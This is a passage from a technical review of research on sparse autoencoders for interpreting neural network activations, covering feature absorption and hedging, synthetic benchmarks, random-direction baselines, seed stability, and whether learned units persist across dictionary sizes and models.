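"Red" and "square" are less vulnerable to absorption. They occur separately and together, so giving each case a single active unit takes three units. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so two units cover the only two cases. Absorption therefore needs no extra units when one variable implies another. Reconstruction error is equal with and without absorption when the strengths p and c are fixed. If they vary independently, the merged unit leaves some error, and whether training favors absorption depends on how heavily it penalizes active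 units.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. Someone who looks only at the examples on which a unit fires can easily miss absorption, because all of those examples do start with S.

### Too few units, or too few active at once

Absorption can occur even when the dictionary has enough units for every variable. When it has too few, a different error appears, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named feature hedging. If two variables tend to occur together and only one has a unit, the SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second variable into that unit.

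Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions of length one, b occurs only with a, and half of the inputs that contain a also contain b. The SAE has one unit for both, and we ignore its bias terms. If the unit points exactly along a, it reproduces the inputs without b perfectly and misses b entirely on the others, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it 32 degrees towards b cuts the error to 0.19. Here the tilt lowers the reconstruction term of the loss, so the SAE would tilt the unit even without a sparsity penalty.

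A dictionary of the right size can have the same problem if too few units may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect of the number of active units, called L0. Suppose a and b each have a unit, but the SAE may activate only one unit per input. A third of the inputs contain only a, a third only b, and a third both. With the true directions, the SAE loses one variable whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.33. The best solution keeps one direction exact and tilts the other by the same 32 degrees, which reduces the error to 0.13.

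Allowing too many active units also leads to mixing, because sparsity rules out rotated versions of the variables, and it rules out fewer of them as the limit rises. On this evidence, L0 has a correct value, although it is usually treated as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that L0 is set too low in most commonly used SAEs.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known variables

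*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one artificial dataset. It has 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the variables form trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. Some variables are common, but most are rare. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 units, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer units than there are true variables.

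They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, with 15 to 45 units active. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest average F1, about 0.88. It is trained to reconstruct the input from the first 128 units alone, then from the first 512, and so on, which encourages the early units to represent broad variables. It reconstructed the input poorly compared with the others.

A matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best, but its units matched the true variables badly. This kind of SAE chooses units one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what the earlier units left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the variables in fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, the SAE's explained variance rose while its matches got worse. They conclude that it exploits chance overlaps between directions. A more powerful method of choosing units can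 therefore reconstruct the activations better with the wrong variables. A similar worry led Bricken and colleagues to prefer a weak encoder.

Linear probes trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent variables, so the information needed to recover these variables was present. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise its F1, whereas an SAE unit counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

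These data satisfy x = Dz by construction (apart from a constant offset), so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis cannot explain the SAEs' errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the errors to the SAEs' designs and training. But with a quarter as many units as variables, an SAE can lower its loss by hedging, and the true directions generally do not minimise that loss. To succeed on the benchmark, an SAE must therefore find the true directions even though others would give better reconstruction.

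### The right size and the right sparsity

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs without these difficulties. Their variables were independent, and they gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active units. But they made the task harder in another way, by using 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions. This ratio of 32 is typical of SAEs for language models, whereas earlier artificial tests had mostly used a ratio of about two.

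In the simplest version, every variable was active equally often, with an average of 20 active per input. Three of the four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the variables. For BatchTopK, one of these three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a learned direction with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps exactly the 20 strongest units on every input, while BatchTopK only fixes the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK's success is odd because the true number of active variables varied from input to input.

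In a more realistic version, some variables were active on one example in 16 and others on about one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the variables and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every variable equally, but some variables are active much more often than others. In this test, the most common 9% of variables account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reproduce much of the variation from a small fraction of the variables. TopK missed over half of the variables, but if those were the rarest ones, they were almost never active. The other three SAEs missed many variables that were active more often. Explained variance was the same for all four SAEs, so it did not reveal this difference.

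Korznikov and colleagues may also have used too few dimensions for activations to be recovered perfectly, even with a perfect dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave an iterative search the true dictionary in smaller simulations and measured how many dimensions it needed to recover the active variables. It needed about 2k ln(m/k), where m is the number of variables and k the number active. If the same formula holds here, 3,200 variables with 20 active need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues provided. The directions could still be learned, since TopK learned them when all variables were equally frequent. By the same formula, SynthSAEBench needs about 420 dimensions and has 768, so the activations were easier to recover there.

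Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again matched the true directions best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 when 20 units were active and 0.83 when 100 were. The other three stayed at or below 0.5, with explained variances between 0.77 and 0.89. TopK did better with 100 active units than with 20, although the true number is 34, which suggests that moving L0 closer to the correct value does not always improve the match.

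### Combinations that never occurred in training

A composable variable should keep its meaning in combinations the SAE has never seen. An SAE's encoder may not preserve that meaning, because it learns its shortcut for inferring the variables in a single pass from the combinations in its training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this directly. One chosen variable appeared only with variables from the first half of the list in training, and only with variables from the second half in the test. In the toy world, this is like training on red squares and red circles and testing on red stars. A simple classifier then predicted from the SAE's activations whether the chosen variable was above 0.5. They compared the SAE with the iterative search, which they ran once with the true dictionary and once with a dictionary it learned from the data.

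With the true dictionary, the search classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly on problems with 50 to 10,000 variables, so it can generalize to unseen combinations when the dictionary is correct. With a learned dictionary, it classified 92% correctly on problems with up to 500 variables, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The SAEs did not consistently outperform the probe at any size.

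SAEs also did badly on combinations like those in training. In one series of experiments with various sizes, the average correlation between their units and the true variables levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even when there were enough dimensions for nearly perfect recovery. New combinations therefore didn't cause much of the failure, although they made it worse.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

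To separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the iterative search. This helped little in most cases. Correlations with the true variables stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas the search reached 0.75–0.95 when it learned its own dictionary. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, because no choice of activations can make up for wrong dictionary directions.

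Their more detailed results are less one-sided. With 100 variables, the TopK SAE's encoder was weaker than its dictionary. The dictionary had an average cosine of 0.93 to the true directions, but only 49% of the units the SAE activated were the right ones. Its activations had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the true variables, while the iterative search, using a TopK dictionary, reached about 0.87 on new combinations.

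The other two designs in this comparison, ReLU and JumpReLU, were hardly sparse at all. With 100 variables, ten of them active, they activated about 90% of their units. Their poor dictionaries may therefore be due more to a sparsity penalty that was too weak than to a problem with SAEs in general.

With 5,000 variables, both parts failed. The learned directions had cosines of only 0.2–0.35 to the true ones, and only 3% of the units that TopK activated were correct. The search could not learn a good dictionary at this size either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as evidence that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. But they used 5,000 training examples with ten active variables each, so in the largest problem, with 10,000 variables, each variable was active in only about five examples. In their experiment with 100 variables, the search's correlation with the truth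 rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The SAEs barely improved with up to 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU got worse. The search may therefore have failed on large problems because it had too little data, but that doesn't explain why SAEs failed on small ones.

They also compared the methods on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using eight text-classification datasets. The search with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, the TopK SAE 94.6% and a probe on the raw activations 95.6%. None of these datasets holds out combinations of concepts, so the comparison doesn't test whether the advantage on new combinations carries over to real models.

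### Sentences with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used data closer to real language while keeping some variables known. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Using linear probes, they confirmed that each concept could be read from the activations separately from the others.

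Most units responded to at most one of the concepts, but each concept was spread over many units. A classifier predicting a concept from the SAE's activations kept improving noticeably until it had at least ten units. Supervised probes matched the concepts much better than the SAEs did. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. The exception was an SAE variant that learns from differences between sentences, which got worse only when the two concepts always occurred together.

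An SAE that uses ten units for one concept has not necessarily made a mistake. The grammar fixes four concepts, but the sentences also differ in their wording, and a model may well represent several kinds of positive remark separately. The four labels are true variables of the data but not the only ones, so this test can show more clearly that an SAE has mixed two concepts than that it has wrongly split one.

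Mueller and colleagues then changed the activations of individual units and measured the effects on the model's later representations and output. A single unit generally affected several concepts, even when the SAE was trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. Changing a unit's activation can therefore affect other concepts even if the unit fires for only one.

### How well do random directions do?

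The usual scores for SAEs on real models don't require known variables. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these scores can detect a bad dictionary by training SAEs with some parts frozen or constrained. In the first version, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and training could adjust only the encoder's thresholds and the dictionary's directions.

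The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 units, of which about 160 are active at a time. "Probing" measures how accurately the single best unit predicts a property of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether swapping activations can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

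| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each unit from examples and used it to predict when the unit would fire. These predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the version with near-random directions.

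Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs. No baseline is close on every score, and which one is closest depends on the score. Across three model layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Directions described as "near random" can still align substantially with true variables. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a true variable, far above the roughly 0.09 that the best of 73,728 random directions would reach by chance. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn, and the encoder determines when a unit fires, which is what the descriptions predict. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the units had descriptions that predicted their firing with more than 70% accuracy. Still,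 the baselines show that a good score for interpretability or editing is weak evidence that a unit's direction is correct.

Frozen SAEs show how high a score can be without proper learning. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds an upper reference point, a perfect oracle that has the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent variables. It also includes 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and several with random or shuffled weights. A benchmark that measures recovery should rank the oracle above every trained SAE.

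### What good reconstruction shows

Of these scores, only explained variance was significantly better for the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons. It measures how closely an SAE fits the activations, and a random dictionary of the same size does clearly worse. But SAEs with the same explained variance of 0.71 recovered anywhere from 7% to 43% of the true variables. On SynthSAEBench, the SAE with the best reconstruction matched the true variables poorly, while the SAE that matched them best had poor reconstruction.

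This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which guarantee the true dictionary only for exact reconstructions. An SAE that misses 15% or 29% of the variance is far from exact. If it also has too few units, or is allowed to activate too few at once, tilted directions reconstruct the data better than the true ones, as in the examples with a and b. Someone who picks the SAE with the lowest error among several such SAEs at equal sparsity may therefore pick the one that mixes its variables most.

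## Do sparse autoencoders trained on real models agree on one set of units?

The true variables in a real model are unknown, but we can test SAEs indirectly by checking whether they agree. If the activations are sums of one minimal set of directions, SAEs should find much the same units whatever their random seed, dictionary size or training texts. Agreement wouldn't prove that the units are right, because two SAEs can make the same mistake. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss in every run, so we should expect it in every run. Disagreement is more informative, because if two SAEs trained in the same way return different units, at most one of them can have found the true set.

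### Units that split

Changing the dictionary size raised the first doubts that sparse autoencoders agree on one set of units. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer language model and found a unit that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three units took its place: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. When a larger dictionary replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones, it is called feature splitting. If splitting never stops, no dictionary size is the right one, and the units depend on the size someone chose.

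Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this doubt in two ways. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of units that can't be divided into smaller ones. Their first test, "stitching", checks for completeness by inserting units from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If adding a unit lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

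Trying every combination of units would take too much computation, so they instead called a unit novel if its cosine similarity with every unit of the smaller SAE was below a threshold of 0.7 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. For GPT-2 they had eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 units. Of the 1,536 units in the second smallest, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. On inputs where this unit was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

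Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this is consistent with a minimal set. Only 768 of the larger SAE's 1,536 units could pair one-to-one with the smaller SAE's 768, so half would be left over even if the larger SAE kept every unit from the smaller one. Novel units would also appear if there were a single true list of variables and the smaller dictionary were too short to hold it.

Some units in the larger SAE resembled several units in the smaller one at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". This is the opposite of splitting, and it is harder to reconcile with a minimal set. Leask and colleagues suspected that the sparsity penalty was pushing large SAEs towards whole-object units, because one active unit is penalized less than two.

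### What "Einstein" is made of

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction using about four of its own 2,304 directions.

The meta-SAE decomposed the direction of a unit that fires on Albert Einstein into a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The components of a rugby unit included sport, Ireland and words that start with R. Given descriptions of a unit's components, a language model picked that unit's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that the units of large SAEs are often compositions of units found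 in smaller SAEs.

However, the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the listed components miss much of a typical direction. For "Einstein", the missing part could be whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists.

The result also fits two accounts of the model. Either the model has no Einstein variable, just a frequent combination of broader ones, or it has an Einstein variable that almost never occurs without "scientist". When one variable implies another, the data do not determine the narrower one's direction, as we saw with "bird" and "animal", and an SAE can add some of "scientist" to "Einstein" without losing accuracy. Under either account, we would expect the "Einstein" direction to overlap with "scientist".

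### Same data, different seed

Changing an SAE's random seed, unlike changing its size, doesn't alter the problem it has to solve. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their seed and reported the result in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

SAEs from different training runs disagree much more when the dictionary is large. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their SAEs with a new seed and paired the units of the two runs one to one, accepting a pair if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They found partners for 92% of the units with a dictionary of 512 units, 87% with 4,096, and 54% with 32,768. These SAEs were all trained on one embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together.

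A minimal set requires SAEs to agree on which units are active for a given input, as well as on the units' directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show that agreement on directions does not guarantee agreement on active units. They prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different units on some share of the inputs.

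Two sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary can activate different units on the same input. Suppose the dictionary contains perpendicular "red" and "square" directions and a third direction halfway between them, all of length one. The vector for a red square, red + square, equals √2 times the third direction. One encoder can represent it with the first two units and another with only the third, and both reconstruct it exactly.

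### A condition that data can test

The restricted isometry condition, familiar from the uniqueness theorems, excludes such dictionaries. In the form that Nelson and colleagues use, it says that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse list z, where δ is small. In other words, units that are active together should be nearly perpendicular. Nobody can check this directly on a realistic dictionary, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 units out of 4,096.

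Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur. They take two inputs from the data, pool the units active on either, and check whether the condition holds for that pool. If two SAEs meet this weaker condition, reconstruct the data well, and activate units in varied enough combinations, they must have nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and signs of the units. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

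The "varied enough" condition again excludes hierarchies, because it requires every unit to have pairs of inputs that share that unit and no other. Two inputs about birds always share "animal" as well, so a dictionary with units for both "bird" and "animal" doesn't qualify.

To measure how far an SAE is from the condition, they take the 80 units that respond most strongly to an input, twice the number allowed to be active. They sum each unit's squared cosines with the other 79, then average the sums. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. A standard TopK SAE trained on the language model Pythia-160M scored 0.18, so its competing units overlap more than random directions would.

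They then made three cumulative changes to the TopK SAE. The first lets activations be negative, so one direction can represent two opposite properties. The second adds a penalty on the overlap just described. The third replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. The table shows the agreement between runs with different seeds on Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. "Direction" is the average cosine between paired units. "Activity" is the number of units active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

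| Version | Direction, Pythia | Activity, Pythia | Direction, DINOv2 | Activity, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Each SAE has 40 active units, so an activity score of 0.40 means the two runs agree on about 23 of them. Negative activations raise that number to about 31 on Pythia but make no difference on DINOv2. The overlap penalty increases agreement on DINOv2 but reduces it on Pythia. On both models, runs of the full version, with all three changes, agree less than runs of the standard SAE.

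On artificial data, the same full version was almost perfectly stable, with an activity score of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for the standard TopK SAE. Part of that gap comes from the design of the data, which allowed the true variables to be negative. A TopK SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it would need two units for each variable.

The five-step encoder, the least stable of the four versions, also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of training the encoder, not to a limit of its design. Another possible explanation is that real activations do not meet the theorem's conditions. None of the SAEs came near the exact reconstruction at which the guarantee becomes tight, and language contains many hierarchies.

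### A list that fills from the top

Peng and colleagues argue that this kind of instability is compatible with a single true set of variables, which they call atoms. They explain this with the recovery principle, the second theorem mentioned earlier. Under this principle, an SAE with too few units for all the atoms still recovers the most common ones, and a larger SAE recovers more of the same set.

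Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m units then recovers atom i, in both its direction and its activity, whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or on the total number of atoms. The theorem assumes that the SAE may activate the right number of units, K, and that its error is within a fixed factor of the best possible. It also assumes that no atom occurs almost exclusively together with another.

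The argument runs as follows.

1. A dictionary that simply lists the m most common atoms errs only when a rarer atom is active. Its average squared error is therefore at most about K · T(m).
2. An SAE within a fixed factor of the best possible error can't do much worse than that. If an atom is far more common than all the omitted atoms together, the SAE must reconstruct most of the combinations that contain it well.
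3. If the SAE reconstructs a combination of K atoms well at all strengths, some set of K learned directions spans nearly the same space as those atoms.
4. Combinations that have only one atom in common then isolate that atom's direction, just as the red-square and red-circle planes isolated "red".

The guarantee is quantitatively weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls off as the square of their rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only like √m, where m is the dictionary size, so doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as large. With eight active atoms, the constant C in the proof is also above 10¹⁸⁰, so the theorem as proved guarantees nothing at any realistic dictionary size. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, and in their simulations SAEs recovered far more atoms than it guarantees. The theorem is a reason to expect a pattern, but evidence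 for it has to come from experiments.

It also doesn't contradict the earlier finding that SAEs with too few units tilt their directions. The recovery principle applies only when everything omitted is rare compared with the atom being recovered, but in the example with a and b, the omitted variable b was half as common as a.

Peng and colleagues draw three predictions from the theory.

1. Many units of a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
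2. SAEs trained on different data should share units for the atoms that are common in both.
3. Large enough SAEs should have units for both a broad variable and the narrower ones beneath it.

The third needs a separate theorem, because a narrow variable that never occurs without its parent violates the assumptions of the first version. In the hierarchical version, the SAE identifies when each variable is active but may not recover its direction.

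### Persistence across sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They embedded about 90 million texts from 13 datasets and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 units. The number of active units rose with size, from 32 to 128.

They called a unit persistent if every larger SAE had a unit that matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. The table gives the percentage of persistent units and, for comparison, the agreement between seeds. In the last two columns, the smaller SAE had 128 active units instead of its usual 32 or 64.

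| Dictionary size | Two seeds, Gemini | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | 128 active, Gemini | 128 active, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

About 70% of the units in the SAEs of size 4,096 survive five or more increases in dictionary size, so larger dictionaries don't simply replace broad units with narrower ones. Chance can't explain this persistence, since the closest of 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given unit. At 32,768 units, persistence on Gemini is only slightly below the agreement between two seeds, so much of the disagreement at that size seems to come from variation between runs and not from growth of the dictionary.

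Persistence mostly falls when the smaller SAE has 128 active units. This doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because only the smaller SAE changed, and some of the larger ones it was compared with still had 64 active units.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows for some error in the learned directions, but it also accepts units that mix concepts. If two SAEs each learn a direction about 33 degrees from the same true direction, with unrelated errors, the learned directions have a cosine of about 0.7 with each other, so a stricter threshold could reject units that are roughly right. But suppose a small SAE has a unit halfway between perpendicular "pet" and "cat" directions, and a larger one has a pure "cat" unit. Their cosine is 0.71, which counts as a match. Comparing activity instead of direction doesn't help, because both units fire on cats. By activity, 60% of the Gemini units and 66% of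 the Nemotron units in the SAEs of size 4,096 were persistent. Persistence therefore shows that something about a unit survives, but the unit may still be a mixture.

More common units were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. At the three largest sizes that could be tested, a randomly chosen persistent unit was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. The link was weaker at the smallest sizes. But this pattern could also have a simpler explanation. An SAE trains on many examples of common properties and few of rare ones, so its common units should vary less between runs whether or not they correspond to atoms.

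In simulations with known atoms, where the theory holds exactly, Peng and colleagues compared units by their activity and found that at least 92% persisted, even with the threshold raised to 0.8. These simulations used realistic differences in frequency and the right number of active units. Persistence in the real models is well below 92%, so either the real SAEs' training is further from ideal, or part of what they fit does not consist of atoms.

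### Overlap across data

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five collections of texts. One collection held the datasets that draw on Wikipedia, and another held the rest. Two more came from splitting the same datasets at random, and the fifth contained all of them. Between 26% and 59% of the units matched across any two collections. When they ran principal component analysis on the same collections, at most 15% of the directions matched, and typically about 1% did.

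The comparison shows that similar data are not enough to make two sets of directions agree. But principal components are a weak baseline, partly because a small change in the data can freely rotate directions that have nearly the same variance. Cluster centres would have been a harder baseline to beat, and so would the partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which did well on several other scores. Peng and colleagues didn't retrain an SAE of this size on the same data with a new seed, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the difference in texts.

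### Broad and narrow units together

The third prediction concerns hierarchies, for which the correct labels are known. Peng and colleagues used 200,000 English words labelled by their first one or two letters, about 69,000 cities labelled by country and continent, and about 123,000 species names labelled from kingdom to genus. For each label, they chose the unit and activation threshold that predicted it best on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. On average, one of the two largest SAEs recovered the labels best at every level of all three hierarchies.

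For the cities, they had to prompt the embedding model with a question, such as which continent a city is in. No SAE of any size could reliably detect the continent from the city names alone. The hierarchy therefore came partly from the prompt, not only from the model's usual representation of a city.

The first-letter example shows how a broad unit can disappear and return. The table follows the best Gemini unit for "starts with a" and gives the share of words it fires on, grouped by their first two letters.

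| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of the words with those prefixes, in place of the broad "starts with a" unit. This is the splitting and absorption that earlier studies described. In the largest SAE, the narrow units are still there, but the broad one fires on nearly all its words again. Someone who stopped at 2,048 units would have concluded that narrower units had replaced the broad one.

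The unit may have come back because the largest SAE could activate more units, rather than because of its size. It could activate 128, while the two smaller SAEs could activate 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs as well, the dip disappeared. They accept that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise argue that most SAEs have too few active units. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding by Chanin and colleagues that no setting of size or sparsity removed absorption in language models. However, Chanin and colleagues trained their SAEs on words inside running text, while Peng and colleagues embedded each word by itself.

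### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with "molecules", their term for learned directions that mix several atoms. Suppose there are three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", all at right angles. A text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog", always at strength 1. The directions an SAE learns depend on how many units it has available for these three atoms.

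- With one unit, the best direction is (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6. It fires on every pet, so it looks like a unit for "pet".
- With two units, the best directions are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. Each fires on one animal, and no unit fires on both.
- With three units, the SAE can have "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and a unit for all pets exists again.

The same sequence appears in the units for first letters. In the SAE with 2,048 units, the "ap" unit's direction is about 0.84 times the largest SAE's "ap" direction plus 0.34 times its "a" direction.

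In this example, two units already reconstruct both kinds of text perfectly, so the last step of the explanation needs another assumption. As with absorption, the merged directions leave an error only if the strengths vary independently, which the hierarchical theorem assumes. If they don't, adding units does not by itself lead an SAE to separate the parent from its children.

Molecules could also explain why some units respond to unrelated things. One unit in the 4,096-unit Gemini SAE fired on the verb "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers toy franchise. Its direction was close to a weighted sum of 17 directions from the 131,072-unit SAE, and the five largest contributions came from separate units for the word, the franchise, the electrical device, general change and geometric operations. The sum had a cosine of 0.975 with the original direction and accounted for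 95% of it, while 17 directions picked in the same way from random ones would account for only about a tenth. But this is a single unit chosen as an illustration.

### Which dictionary holds the atoms?

Leask and colleagues decompose a large SAE's units into a small set of directions and conclude that the large SAE's units are composite. Peng and colleagues use nearly the same method to decompose a small SAE's units into a large SAE's directions, and they conclude that the small SAE's units are composite. A successful decomposition can't show which SAE's units are more elementary, because overlapping directions can often be written in terms of one another, just as a = b + c can be rearranged to b = a − c.

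Peng and colleagues use the directions of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and they acknowledge that these directions have not been shown to be atoms. Every analysis that uses them counts each direction as a single atom by definition, though an SAE with twice as many units might split some of them further.

One of their measurements doesn't depend on this choice. If the units for "ap", "ab" and other beginnings all contain some of the "a" direction, they should overlap, and the overlap should go away once "a" has its own unit. Among 22 units for words starting with "a", the median cosine was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 units and 0.01 in the one with 131,072. This is good evidence that the narrow units in the larger SAE no longer contain the shared "a" direction. The larger SAE also had twice as many active units, so again either its size or the number of active units could be responsible.

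Sparsity could explain much of the conflict between the two studies. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the dictionary grew 128-fold while the average number of active units only rose from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues' reasoning implies that an SAE with many more units, but few more active at once, will use the new units to represent combinations. "Einstein" would then be a combination of "scientist", "German" and whatever is specific to him, produced by the limit on active units and not by the language model. We could test this by training large SAEs with several times as many active units on GPT-2 and checking whether the "Einstein" direction still contains "scientist".

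Without such tests, any failure to find stable units could be blamed on the wrong number of active units. The theory predicts stable units when this number is right, but nobody knows the right number for a real model. An independent way to set it would fix this. Peng and colleagues point to a proposal by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to choose the number at which the learned directions overlap least.

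The kind of model may matter too. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text and is trained to place related texts together. A language model computes an internal vector for every token, which also has to carry grammar, position and whatever helps predict the next word. Leask and colleagues found composite units in language models, while the best results for persistence come from embedding models. Peng and colleagues call the internal activations of language models the natural next place to test their predictions.

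### Two models, one list?

If the variables are features of the world, or at least of human text, SAEs trained on different models should find some of the same ones. Each model has its own space, so directions can't be compared across models, but activations on the same text can. Peng and colleagues ran their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs on the same 89 million texts and paired units whose activations were correlated. About 11,000 of the 131,072 units in each SAE (8%) had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. As the SAEs grew, the number of pairs rose, but the share of units that were paired generally fell.

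Some of the pairs are about quite specific topics. Both SAEs had a unit for trade tariffs and protectionism, with a correlation of 0.65, and one for the half-angle identities of trigonometry, with a correlation of 0.58. Other pairs matched less closely. Two units that both seemed to be about clarifying what a term means had a correlation of 0.35, and many texts that activated one did not activate the other at all.

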